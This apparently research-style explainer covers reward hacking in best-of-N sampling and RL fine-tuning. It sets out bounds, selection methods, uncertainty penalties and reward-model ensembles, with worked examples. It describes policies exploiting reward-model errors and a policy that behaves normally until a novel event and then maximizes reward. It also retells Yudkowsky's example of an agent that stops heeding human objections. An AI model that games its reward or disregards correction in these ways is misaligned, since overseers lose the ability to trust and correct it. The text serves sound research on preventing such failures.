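The table compares several invented changes to a policy. The last column is the change-of-measure allowance, σ√(2 KL), using KL per answer.

| Change to the policy | Draws | KL per answer (nats) | KL per token (nats) | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 varied answers of 200 tokens | 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.03 | 3.4σ |
| Best of 1,000 when only two one-token answers are possible | 1,000 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.2σ |
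| Always using one of a million equally likely 20-token wordings | none | 13.8 | 0.69 | 5.3σ |
| A small shift at every token of a 1,000-token answer | none | 50 | 0.05 | 10σ |
| Taking a one-in-a-million action in 1% of 1,000-token answers | none | 0.08 | 0.00008 | 0.4σ |

The number of draws is misleading when many draws are the same. KL corrects for this in the second row, because repeated answers don't move the policy any further.

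KL can be misleading when answers differ only in wording. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) splits the KL between two policies into the change in which actions they choose and the average change in how they word each action. In the third row, all 13.8 nats come from wording. If the reward model's errors depend only on meaning, the overestimate hasn't changed and the policy needs no extra allowance. But if the reward model overrates certain phrases, the policy may be exploiting it through its choice of wording.

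Dearnaley's count of the options close enough to the top to win would handle both cases if it counted answers with the same error as one option. But a developer would have to know which answers share errors. Retraining the reward model on resampled comparisons could reveal some of these, as Marchenko and Somov's resampling did for prompts, but it would miss errors common to all the retrained models. For reinforcement learning, the developer would also have to train a new policy on each retrained model to see how the policy's answers changed.

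Reporting KL per token hides the effect of answer length. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) explains that the KL for a whole answer is the expected sum of the KLs at each token. A shift of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over 20 tokens and 50 nats over 1,000, so the allowance rises from 1.4σ to 10σ. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) bounds how varied a model's answers are, and this bound also grows with the square root of the length when KL per token is constant. It rules nothing out once total KL exceeds one nat.

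An average over tokens also does not show where the changes are. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Next-token probabilities were nearly unchanged at more than 83% of token positions, and at more than 98% with a more restrictive training method. Yet replacing a small share of the trained model's tokens with the base model's choices reduced its accuracy to the base model's level.

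KL per answer can also be small when a change is rare but serious. In the table's last row, the policy takes the action 10,000 times as often as before, but 99% of its answers are unaffected, so the KL is only 0.08 nats. The allowance of 0.4σ may be correct for the average answer and still offer little protection if the action is disastrous. Chi-squared divergence, which gives more weight to large changes in probability, would be about 100. Averaging KL over prompts has a similar effect. A policy that moves 50 nats on one prompt in 10,000 and stays the same on the rest has an average KL of 0.005 nats.

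Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove a stronger result for a policy's KL over its whole lifetime. They assume the base policy is an ideal Bayesian predictor of what trusted people would do. In a situation that has never occurred before, such a predictor can't rule out simple behaviors, even ones those people would never choose. One simple behavior is to act normally until some new event happens and then do whatever maximizes reward.

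The KL divergence a trained policy needs to adopt this behavior depends mainly on how many bits it takes to describe the event and the reward. It doesn't depend on how long the policy acts afterwards or how safe the people were. More training data helps very slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

Cohen and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a real language model, which is not an ideal Bayesian predictor, and found a milder version of the problem, with bad but not catastrophic results. They still consider KL better than some other measures of distance, because it heavily penalizes making a nearly impossible action common. But a base policy may give a disastrous action more probability than the people it imitates would. A σ measured on the base policy's ordinary answers does not predict the overestimates in a situation that has never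 arisen.

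## Best-of-N with a reward model that is accurate only on average

The change-of-measure bound assumes that the base policy very rarely writes answers that the reward model greatly overrates. Developers usually know only an average error, often the mean squared error, which they measure by comparing the reward model's scores with true values on a sample of ordinary answers. Setting σ to its square root, the root-mean-square error, gives a value in the same units as the scores but can make the logarithmic rule fail badly. A few answers can have large errors even when the average is small, and best-of-N tends to pick those answers.

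### A rare answer worth nothing

Suppose scores and true values both run from 0 to 1, and a reward model scores 99.75% of the base policy's answers exactly right. The other 0.25% are worth 0 but score 1. The mean squared error is then 0.0025, for a root-mean-square error of 0.05. This is an excellent reward model by ordinary standards, and it ranks two random answers correctly about 99.5% of the time.

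Best-of-N picks a worthless answer whenever it draws one, because nothing else scores as high. The chance of drawing at least one is 1 − 0.9975ᴺ, which is 22% for 100 draws and 92% for 1,000. The reward model scores worthless answers one point too high and the rest exactly right, so the average overestimate for the chosen answer equals this chance. The last column of the table assumes the true values of the other answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

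| Draws (N) | Average overestimate of the winner | Allowance from the logarithmic rule with σ = 0.05 | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

The allowance is large enough up to about 60 draws, but at 1,000 draws the overestimate is five times the allowance. The rule's proof is still correct. Bounded errors always meet the light-tail condition for some σ once their small average is subtracted, but the smallest such σ here is about 0.29. That σ gives an allowance of 1.07 for 1,000 draws, which is valid but useless because the scale ends at 1.

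A valid allowance would not change the winner either, because it lowers every score equally. The developer has to draw fewer answers or select among them differently.

Checking ordinary answers is an inefficient way to find the problem. A sample of 100 contains no worthless answer 78% of the time, so the measured error would usually be zero. To be 95% confident that best-of-1,000 picks a worthless answer less than 5% of the time, a developer would have to check almost 60,000 ordinary answers and find no worthless ones. Checking the winners of about 60 best-of-1,000 searches would give the same confidence if none of them were worthless.

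### How fast the allowance must grow

Best-of-N can make any particular answer at most N times as likely as it was under the base policy, because an answer can win only if it is among the N draws, and the chance of that is at most N times its chance in a single draw. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to bound the winner's error when only the mean squared error is known. The union bound covers errors with exponential tails, and this reasoning gives an allowance when less is known about the errors.

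1. Suppose the developer knows only the mean absolute error, a. Best-of-N multiplies each answer's contribution to this average by at most N, so the winner's average overestimate is at most N·a.
2. Suppose the developer knows the mean squared error, ε². The winner's mean squared error is then at most N·ε². The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so the winner's average overestimate is at most ε√N.
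3. Suppose the chance of an overestimate above t is at most exp(−t/b), which is an exponential tail with scale b. The chance that any of N overestimates exceeds t is at most N·exp(−t/b), and never more than 1. Adding up these chances over all positive t shows that the largest overestimate averages at most b(ln N + 1).
4. For light-tailed errors, the allowance is σ√(2 ln N), as before.

The last three columns of the table give the allowance as a multiple of a, ε, b or σ.

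| What the developer knows about the errors | Allowance | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error a | N·a | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Mean squared error ε² | ε√N | 10 | 32 | 1,000 |
| Exponential tail with scale b | b(ln N + 1) | 5.6 | 7.9 | 14.8 |
| Light tail with scale σ | σ√(2 ln N) | 3.0 | 3.7 | 5.3 |

Going from a thousand draws to a million therefore raises the allowance by less than half if the errors are light-tailed, but by a factor of 32 if only the mean squared error is known. If scores and true values lie between 0 and 1, no overestimate can exceed 1. With ε = 0.05, the allowance reaches that limit at 400 draws, and beyond that, knowing the mean squared error doesn't rule out any possible overestimate. To keep the allowance below 0.1 for a million draws, ε must be below 0.0001.

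These allowances cover the worst reward model consistent with what the developer knows, and which model is worst depends on N. In the example, the overestimate grows almost in proportion to N at first, levels off at 1, and never exceeds 64% of ε√N. A developer who knew only ε could not count on the overestimate staying that far below ε√N.

### Coverage and the best number of draws

A search also needs enough draws to find a good answer. Huang and colleagues measure this with *coverage*, or how much probability the base policy gives to the answers of some better policy, called the comparator. The coverage coefficient, C, is the average, over answers drawn from the comparator, of the answer's probability under the comparator divided by its probability under the base policy, so a low C means good coverage. For example, if the base policy is right one time in 16 and the comparator gives only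 the right answers, in the same proportions as the base policy does, C is 16.

Their main bound concerns the shortfall, which is the comparator's average true value minus the winner's. Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, for scores between 0 and 1 and a large enough N, it is

shortfall ≤ C/N + ε√N

The proof compares best-of-N with an imaginary procedure that tries to imitate the comparator by choosing from the same N draws.

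1. The imitation can fail if the draws contain too few of the comparator's answers. This costs about C/N.
2. Best-of-N always picks the highest score, so its winner scores at least as high as the imitation's choice.
3. The winner may have a lower true value despite its higher score. The reward model may underrate the imitation's choice, by about ε√C on average, or overrate the winner, by at most ε√N. N is larger than C here, so the second error dominates.

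More draws reduce the first term of the bound and increase the second. With ε = 0.01 and C = 16, the sum is smallest at about 220 draws, where it is 0.22. The bound omits constants, so these figures are illustrative, not guaranteed.

A better proof could not remove the √N. For any N, Huang and colleagues construct a problem with three possible answers, one of which the base policy gives with probability 1/(2N). The reward model overrates this answer by ε√N, or by 1 if that is smaller, and scores it highest, so best-of-N picks it whenever it is drawn. This happens at least 39% of the time, so the average loss is at least 0.39·ε√N as long as ε√N is at most 1. With 100 draws and ε = 0.05, the reward model overrates the bad answer by half a point and best-of-N loses about 0.2 points on average.

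They also show that on some problems with good coverage, no choice of N reduces the shortfall below roughly ε to the power of two thirds, so making the reward model ten times as accurate reduces the shortfall only by a factor of 4.6. The smallest shortfall any method can guarantee is about ε√C, which is 0.04 in the numerical example. This limit exists because the scores do not show where the errors are. The comparator's answers could be better than their scores indicate, and no method can detect this.

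Huang and colleagues tested best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They generated about 20,000 answers to each problem and repeatedly sampled from them to simulate searches of different sizes. With OASST, a weak reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, while the reward model's score for the selected answer kept rising. Gao and colleagues had found the same pattern, but Huang and colleagues measured true value by whether the final answer was correct.

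### Sampling above a threshold

Best-of-N uses one number, N, both to find good answers and to limit how strongly it selects for high scores. InferenceTimePessimism, the alternative Huang and colleagues propose, separates the two by adding a second number, β, that sets how cautious the selection is. For scores between 0 and 1, it works as follows.

1. Draw N answers from the base policy and score them.
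2. Find the threshold τ at which the average of max(0, score − τ) over the N answers equals β. Answers below the threshold count as zero in this average.
3. Draw another N answers and go through them one at a time. Reject any answer that scores below τ, and accept any other with probability (score − τ)/(1 − τ).
4. Return the first accepted answer. If the method accepts none, return one more random answer from the base policy.

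The experiments used the same N answers for both stages, and returned the highest-scoring answer if the method accepted none.

With enough draws, this procedure multiplies the base probability of each answer scoring above the threshold τ by (score − τ)/β. The result is the policy with the highest average score after subtracting β/2 times the chi-squared divergence from the base policy. This divergence equals the new policy's coverage coefficient minus 1, so it is large when the new policy makes some of its answers much more likely than the base policy does. Above the threshold, an answer's weight grows linearly with its score, whereas a KL penalty would make it grow exponentially.

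In the example with worthless answers, setting β to 0.02 gives a threshold of about 0.8. The method always accepts an answer that scores 1, accepts one that scores 0.9 about half the time, and accepts about one answer in ten overall. This makes worthless answers about ten times as common, or 2.5% of the results. The average true value is 0.91 and stays there however many more answers the developer draws. Best-of-N reaches almost the same value at 20 draws but falls to 0.08 at 1,000.

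For any policy, the reward model's average overestimate is at most ε√C′, where C′ is the policy's own coverage coefficient. For best-of-N, C′ is about N/2 when no two answers tie, so the bound keeps growing with N. For InferenceTimePessimism, C′ can't be much above 1/β, so more draws do no harm and only bring the results closer to the intended policy.

The chi-squared penalty can also be seen as a form of pessimism, because subtracting it from a policy's average score gives a lower bound on the policy's average true value, up to a constant. This follows from ε√C′ ≤ βC′/2 + ε²/(2β). The KL penalty's lower bound required light-tailed errors, but this one requires only a bound on the mean squared error.

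### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Leaving out constants, Huang and colleagues' guarantee for InferenceTimePessimism is

shortfall ≤ ε√C + βC + ε²/β

The guarantee holds for every N above roughly 1/β, again ignoring a logarithmic factor. The second term dominates if β is too large, because the method is too conservative, and the third dominates if β is too small, because the method exploits the reward model's errors. Setting β to ε/√C makes all three terms equal, and the guarantee then matches the best that any method can achieve, up to a constant. With ε = 0.01 and C = 16, β is 0.0025 and the method needs at least several hundred draws.

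To use this formula, the developer must know the reward model's mean squared error and the coverage of good answers for the prompt, neither of which is easy to measure. In the example, checking a sample of 100 answers would usually give an estimate of zero for ε, and the formula would then set the penalty to zero. With β at 0.0001, the method returns a worthless answer 30% of the time, however many answers it draws. Coverage is hardest to estimate for difficult prompts, where the base policy may give a good answer only once in thousands of attempts.

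The guarantee is also only a lower limit on performance, so true value may still fall as N grows if it starts above that limit, as Huang and colleagues point out. In their experiments, a range of β values reduced the decline in accuracy, but avoiding it entirely usually required tuning β.

The table shows their results on GSM8K with 8,192 draws. ARMO-RM is a stronger reward model, built on an 8-billion-parameter language model. Each figure is the percentage change from the base policy's accuracy, so a rise from 40% to 50% correct appears as +25.

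| Base policy | Best-of-N, OASST | InferenceTimePessimism, OASST | Best-of-N, ARMO-RM | InferenceTimePessimism, ARMO-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +0.3 | +5.9 | +4.8 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +5.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |

With the weak reward model, best-of-N was worse than taking a single random answer, and InferenceTimePessimism prevented this loss. With the strong model, best-of-N did slightly better for three base policies and much better for Mistral-7B. The comparison gives InferenceTimePessimism an advantage because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for each case but kept N at 8,192. They report that the two methods perform similarly when N is also tuned.

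Their theory predicts this similarity for answers that are either right or wrong. Best-of-N comes close to the best possible guarantee when the comparator's largest probability ratio is not much above its average. The ratios are all equal if the comparator gives only right answers, in the same proportions as the base policy. Huang and colleagues expect a larger difference on tasks where quality varies more, such as writing proofs, but did not test this.

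Mean squared error may be a poor guide to how well a search performs, as the strong reward model shows. Huang and colleagues plotted this model's scores for one GSM8K problem, and the highest-scoring right answer scored above every wrong one. Best-of-N would therefore always succeed on that problem with enough draws, even if the model's average error were large. The result of a wide search depends on which answers score highest, while the average error mostly reflects the other answers.

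### Two challenges to the method

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) also tested InferenceTimePessimism on GSM8K and two other sets of questions, with up to 1,024 draws. The method avoided best-of-N's decline but stopped improving early, even where the reward model was reliable enough to justify more selection.

Their alternative adjusts the penalty for each prompt based on the highest scores. If many answers score close to the maximum, which they call a heavy tail, the penalty moves toward the chi-squared penalty. If few do, it moves toward a KL penalty, which selects more aggressively. This method reached higher true values than InferenceTimePessimism while avoiding most of the decline. But it can't replace information about the reward model's errors, because the adjustment depends only on the scores. It would treat a perfect reward model and a badly flawed one alike if their scores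 had the same distribution.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object to using mean squared error. Doubling every score changes the mean squared error without changing which answer wins. Developers also usually train reward models on comparisons between answers, so there may be no true numerical value to measure the error against.

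They instead measure how often the reward model and the true preferences disagree about which of two random answers from the base policy is better. They judge a search by its win rate, the chance that its answer beats a new answer from the base policy. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any method can be, and InferenceTimePessimism can be much worse than another form of regularization.

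Changing the measure doesn't make a wide search safe. In the example, the reward model disagrees with the truth on only 0.5% of pairs, but best-of-1,000 has a win rate of about 8%. Sriraman and Block agree that best-of-N fails when N is too large. Their variant applies a penalty when an answer becomes more than M times as likely as under the base policy, and its guarantee does not worsen with N. Picking at random from the top tenth of the base policy's answers has a similar effect, with M equal to 10. In the example, this would return a worthless answer 2.5% of the time.

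### Stopping at the peak

A developer who can check the true value of some responses may not need a new selection method. If true value rises to a single peak and then falls as N grows, the developer only needs to find the peak and stop there. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this called HedgeTune.

1. Collect a set of answers with both reward-model scores and true values. The true values might come from people or from a judge too expensive to use on every answer.
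2. Replace each score with its percentile, u, written as a number between 0 and 1.
3. Weight each percentile by N·uᴺ⁻¹, the factor for best-of-N, to estimate how the winner's average true value changes with N.
4. Find the N at which the rate of change is zero, and round it to a whole number.

With accurate data, this gives about 20 draws in the example. The developer needs the true values only once, for calibration, but must also know that the zero found in the last step is the peak.

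Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for any bounded true value, the winner's average true value either moves in one direction as N grows or has exactly one turning point. The theorem is too broad. Suppose answers are worth 1 if their scores are in the bottom half or between the 99th and 99.99th percentiles, and 0 otherwise. The winner's average value falls from 0.51 with one draw to 0.07 with six, rises to 0.95 with 463, and falls again to 0.37 with 10,000. HedgeTune could return six, the worst choice in that range. The proof mistakenly applies a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with N.

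*Whether or Where?* (2026) proves that there is a single peak in N under a narrower condition, which is that true value rises with score percentile up to some point and falls above it. The benefit of one more draw is the sum of these rises and falls, each weighted by uᴺ(1 − u), where u is the percentile as a fraction. Increasing N shrinks the weights at low percentiles faster than those at high ones. The falls therefore count for more relative to the rises as N grows, so once another draw stops helping, no later draw helps.

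The example meets this condition, because true value rises with the score until the top-scoring 0.25% of answers. But the average over prompts may not meet it, even if every prompt does. *Whether or Where?* describes a mixture of easy prompts that peak early and hard ones that peak late, which can give the average several turning points. A single N for all prompts would then be too large for some and too small for others.

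Khalaf and colleagues tested their method, HedgeTune, on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. As in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a larger reward model supplied both the true values and the labels for training smaller reward models. In some cases, a quarter of the labels were wrong. When true value rose and then fell, HedgeTune found a good stopping point. In some runs, the reward model was misleading from the start, so the best choice was a single random answer.

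They also tuned a softer form of best-of-N that favors high-scoring answers but doesn't always pick the highest. In a simulation where scores were correct except in the top 5%, where higher scores meant lower true value, the tuned version achieved about 10% more true value than ordinary best-of-N from about 50 draws onward.

The peak can be hard to locate even when scores are normally distributed. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers right answers with a higher average score than wrong ones, but wrong answers with more variable scores. Best-of-N accuracy then rises at first and eventually falls, because the highest scores increasingly belong to wrong answers. The best wrong answer typically catches up with the best right one at about

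N = exp((difference in average scores)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, this happens at about 7 draws. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.25, it takes about 3,000 draws, so a small error in measuring the spread can change the number of draws by orders of magnitude. A wider search therefore may not find better answers even when scores are light-tailed and the allowance for overestimation grows slowly.

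HedgeTune avoids assuming a normal distribution, but it still needs enough checked answers near the top of the ranking. In the example, a calibration set of 400 answers has a 37% chance of containing no worthless ones. True value would then appear to rise all the way to the top of the ranking, and HedgeTune would not limit the search.

More true values would help the developer choose N or β, but these methods would still treat two answers with the same score alike, even if one resembles the reward model's training data and the other is unlike anything in it. Distinguishing them requires a penalty computed for each answer.

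## Penalties for unfamiliar answers

A penalty that is larger for unfamiliar answers can steer a search away from the answers that the reward model is most likely to score wrongly. Jin, Yang and Wang derived such a penalty for linear models, and its multiplier does not depend on how many actions the learner compares. If a similar penalty worked for language models, it might not have to grow with N.

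### Predicting the reward model's features

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested such a penalty with best-of-N in *From Curiosity to Caution*. Their method, which they call caution, reverses curiosity, a technique that rewards a learner for reaching situations it predicts badly.

1. Freeze the reward model and record the features that its first ten layers compute for an answer.
2. Train a second, simpler network to predict those features. The training data are up to 5,000 answers that the base policy wrote to ordinary questions, and nobody has to judge their quality.
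3. For each new answer, measure the squared difference between the predicted features and the real ones. This prediction error tends to be small for typical answers and large for unusual ones.
4. Put rewards and prediction errors on a common scale, subtract a fixed weight times the error from the reward, and pick the answer with the highest result.

The base policy, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, generated up to 512 answers to each question. The reward model came from the OpenAssistant project. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on GSM8K questions, then tested it on new GSM8K questions, harder mathematics (MATH-500) and a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table gives the percentage of questions for which the selected answer was correct.

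| Benchmark | Selection by | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Reward alone | 79.3 | 71.5 |
| GSM8K | Familiarity alone | 81.3 | 80.3 |
| GSM8K | Reward minus penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | Reward alone | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| MATH-500 | Familiarity alone | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| MATH-500 | Reward minus penalty | 12.3 | 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | Reward alone | 17.3 | 1.7 |
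| BigBench-Hard | Familiarity alone | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | Reward minus penalty | 18.5 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed about four fifths of the decline. The remaining 1.5-point decline may be partly chance, because the best accuracy is the highest of ten measurements, so the optimizer's curse inflates it slightly. On BigBench-Hard, the penalty removed only about half of the decline, and ignoring the reward model worked much better than correcting it.

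### How much weight the penalty needs

On GSM8K, Yu and colleagues also varied the weight from 0 (reward alone) to 1 (familiarity alone). For comparison, they tried predicting the features of a random, untrained network instead of the reward model's.

| Weight on familiarity | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 | Accuracy at N = 512, random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9 | 71.2 | 71.2 |
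| 0.2 | 79.5 | 72.5 | 71.3 |
| 0.4 | 80.3 | 76.0 | 72.1 |
| 0.6 | 81.5 | 80.2 | 73.1 |
| 0.8 | 82.1 | 81.0 | 74.9 |
| 1 | 81.3 | 79.8 | 72.9 |

The paper gives the weight for the main experiments as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another, but only 0.8 fits the main results. On this scale, a weight of 0.8 means familiarity counts four times as much as the reward.

A fixed weight therefore worked well on GSM8K, but the experiment can't show that a weight growing with N would be worse. The logarithmic rule's multiplier, √(2 ln N), rises by a factor of 1.7 between 8 and 512 draws. Starting from a weight of 0.8, that would raise the ratio of familiarity to reward from 4 to 1 to about 7 to 1, which is a weight of 0.87. Accuracy at 512 draws differs by only 1.2 points between weights of 0.8 and 1, so the effect of this increase would be hard to detect.

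Familiarity alone does almost as well as the best combination, which suggests that the method does more than correct the reward model's errors. Some of the benefit comes from formatting. The instructions required the final number to follow a special marker, and typical answers complied. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer without the marker first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, a short, correct answer in the right format moved from 976th to first. Penalizing missing markers is useful, but the same penalty may not detect a subtle mistake in a well-formatted argument.

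A better predictor also does not necessarily measure unfamiliarity more precisely. The predictors that fitted the reward model's features most closely had about half the prediction error of the simpler ones, but accuracy at 512 draws was lower with them, at 78 to 80% compared with 81 to 82%. Yu and colleagues think the closer-fitting predictors also learned to predict the features of unusual answers, so those answers no longer stood out.

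### When a fixed weight is enough

Yu and colleagues prove that a fixed weight can suffice in a simplified model. Each answer is a list of numbers, normally distributed under the base policy, that can vary in familiar and unfamiliar directions. The true value is a linear function of the familiar part. The reward model is also linear and scores the familiar part correctly, but its score wrongly depends on the unfamiliar part too.

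1. The overestimate is a linear function of the unfamiliar part. It is therefore at most L times the length of that part, where L is the strength of the reward model's response to it.
2. Subtract a penalty of L times that length. The penalized score then never exceeds the true value, for any answer.
3. The true value does not depend on the unfamiliar part, so the best answer in the draw is no more unfamiliar than average. Its penalized score is below its true value by L times the average length, on average.
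4. The winner's penalized score is at least as high as the best answer's, and its true value is at least as high as its own penalized score. The winner therefore falls short of the best answer by at most L times the average length, whatever N is.

The penalty does not need to grow with N because it is an upper bound on the error of every answer, however many are searched. If unfamiliarity predicted only the typical size of an error, some of the N errors would exceed it by chance, and the multiplier would again have to grow like √(2 ln N).

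The guarantee can still be too weak to help. Suppose the true value and the reward model's error both have a standard deviation of 1. With one unfamiliar direction, the penalized search has an average shortfall of at most 0.8 for any N, while the shortfall from plain best-of-N is 0.95 at 1,000 draws and keeps growing. If there are 100 unfamiliar directions and the reward model responds to only one, the penalty counts all 100. The guaranteed limit on the shortfall then rises to about 10, which plain best-of-N would need more than 10²⁵⁰ draws to exceed. At 512 draws, the best answer is worth 3.0 on average. Plain best-of-N would find one worth about 2.2, and the penalized search would find one worth about 1.9, because most of the penalty is noise.

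The proof also assumes that the predictor's training answers have no unfamiliar part. In the experiments, those answers came from the same base policy as the answers being judged, so the penalty measured how unusual an answer was for that policy, not how far it was from the reward model's training data. Yu and colleagues present the proof's model as an aid to intuition, not a realistic description of language models.

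### Wrong answers that look certain

A penalized score is still an evaluator, so the optimizer's curse applies to it too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI alignment, made this objection to uncertainty penalties in the Arbital article *Goodhart's Curse*. The title combines the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target.

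The article describes ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, with a standard deviation of $100. An agent that picks the highest estimate chooses a bad action about 90% of the time. Subtracting two standard deviations from every estimate reduces this to about 5%. But if the agent mistakenly uses a standard deviation of $2 for just one of the bad actions, that action gets almost no penalty, and the agent chooses a bad action about 40% of the time.

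Yudkowsky argues that a very wide search will find such mistakes and select two kinds of option. In the first, the agent has underestimated its own uncertainty. In the second, the agent is right to be certain about the goal it was given, but that goal differs from what people want.

The second problem can get worse as the agent learns more. In Yudkowsky's example, developers define human values by reference to human brains. At first the agent knows little about brains, so it is cautious and pays attention when people object. Later it scans a brain, becomes certain that the definition favors giving everyone heroin, and stops treating objections as evidence. Until then, its caution had protected people from a mistake in the definition. An agent could remain extremely uncertain, but Yudkowsky expects that it might then never act, or that its developers would switch off the caution in cases that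 seemed safe.

The declines that remain in the experiments by Yu and colleagues fit the first kind of failure better than the second. On BigBench-Hard, selecting by familiarity alone lost 0.9 points between its peak and 512 draws, while selecting by the combined score lost 7.5, so the most familiar answers were not getting much worse as the search widened. More likely, the reward model's errors were larger than on GSM8K, and a weight that suited GSM8K was too small. Selecting by familiarity alone is a more direct test for answers that look safe but are wrong. Its declines were 0.9 to 1.7 points, which is small enough to be partly chance.

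These results are only a weak test of the objection, though. If the base policy produces a wrong answer that looks familiar and is overrated once in a million attempts, a search of 512 draws has about a 0.05% chance of finding one. All the draws come from the policy whose answers trained the predictor, and that policy does not adapt to the penalty. Reinforcement learning against the penalized score, or a search that followed its gradient, could find such answers much more efficiently.

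### Disagreement among reward models

A more common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and measure how much they disagree. The developer averages their scores for an answer and subtracts a multiple of the scores' standard deviation. If one model overrates an answer and the others don't, averaging reduces the error and the penalty reduces the score further.

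Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran the standard early test in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, which also determined the text each model saw. They then made five reward models from each, again with different seeds. The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary answers. But when two with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, their picks differed more than half the time.

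On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-N with a single reward model beat the starting policy in 85.3% of comparisons, as judged by a larger reward model. Averaging the scores of five reward models raised this to 87.3% when they shared their pretraining and 90% when they didn't. Subtracting the standard deviation of the scores from the average helped slightly with the smaller reward models on summaries, but the plain average usually performed best or close to it.

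Reinforcement learning revealed errors that all five models shared. In one training set, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, while a policy trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that far from the training data, all the models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so their disagreement stays low.

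### What disagreement cannot measure

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what disagreement can detect. In a simple version of their model, reward model j gives an answer the score

true value + b + c + uⱼ

Here b is an error that all the reward models share and that is the same for every answer to the prompt, c is a shared error that varies between answers, and uⱼ is reward model j's own error. Both c and uⱼ average zero over the base policy's answers. Subtracting one model's score from another's cancels b, c and the true value, so disagreement depends only on the models' own errors.

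Suppose c and each uⱼ are independent with variance 1. The average score of five models then has an error variance of 1 + 1/5 = 1.2 around b, or a standard deviation of 1.10. A developer who estimated that standard deviation from the models' disagreement would get √(1/5), or 0.45, less than half the real figure. With 100 models, the estimate falls to 0.10 while the real standard deviation is still 1.00. Adding models therefore reduces the penalty much faster than it reduces the error.

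For light-tailed errors, Afrin and Shihab prove that best-of-N has

average overestimate of the winner ≤ b + √(2v ln N)

where √v is the light-tail scale of the average score's error around b. The proof is the one behind the logarithmic rule, with b added at the end. A penalty of √(2v ln N) covers the second term and leaves b. With one draw the penalty is zero and the average overestimate is already b, so no formula based only on N can tell the developer how large b is.

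The constant b doesn't change which answer wins. A shared error on only some answers is worse, because the search selects for it. Suppose all answers are equally good, the average score has normal noise with scale σ, and every reward model overrates lists by 3σ. If 1% of answers are lists, a single random answer is overrated by only 0.03σ on average. The best of 1,000 is usually a list and is overrated by about 4.5σ, compared with an allowance of 3.7σ. For a million draws, the figures are about 6.9σ and 5.3σ. The gap between the error and the allowance slowly approaches 3σ as N grows.

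Only outside evidence of true value can reveal a shared error like this, because the scores would be the same if lists really were 3σ better. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that a policy trained against a growing ensemble approaches the policy that the true reward would produce. But their proof assumes unbiased errors, and they note that reward hacking persists when the models share errors.

### How much current models share

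Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models made such similar mistakes that the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes.

All nine models gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 items, and 29 of those labels were wrong. A penalty for disagreement would be zero on all 29. Independent models with the same accuracy would almost never be unanimous and wrong. Many items were ambiguous enough for people to disagree about, so the error rate may be lower on clearer questions.

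A developer who judged the risk of a unanimous error from how often pairs of models fail together would probably underestimate it. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems, or 5.2%, about 2.5 times the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs. Because 17 is a small number, the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 3.4. A mistake in the answer key would also count as a shared failure, and the models were solving problems rather than judging answers.

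Afrin and Shihab compared ways of combining five reward models on 120 GSM8K problems. A very small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and 44 of the problems had at least one right answer. The best single reward model selected a right answer for 9 problems, the plain average for 12, and both the average with a disagreement penalty and the lowest of the five scores for 13. These differences are too small to show that the penalty improves on averaging. The five-model average did improve accuracy over the mean of the single reward models, by 2.8 percentage points, and it reduced how much the selected answer's score was inflated.

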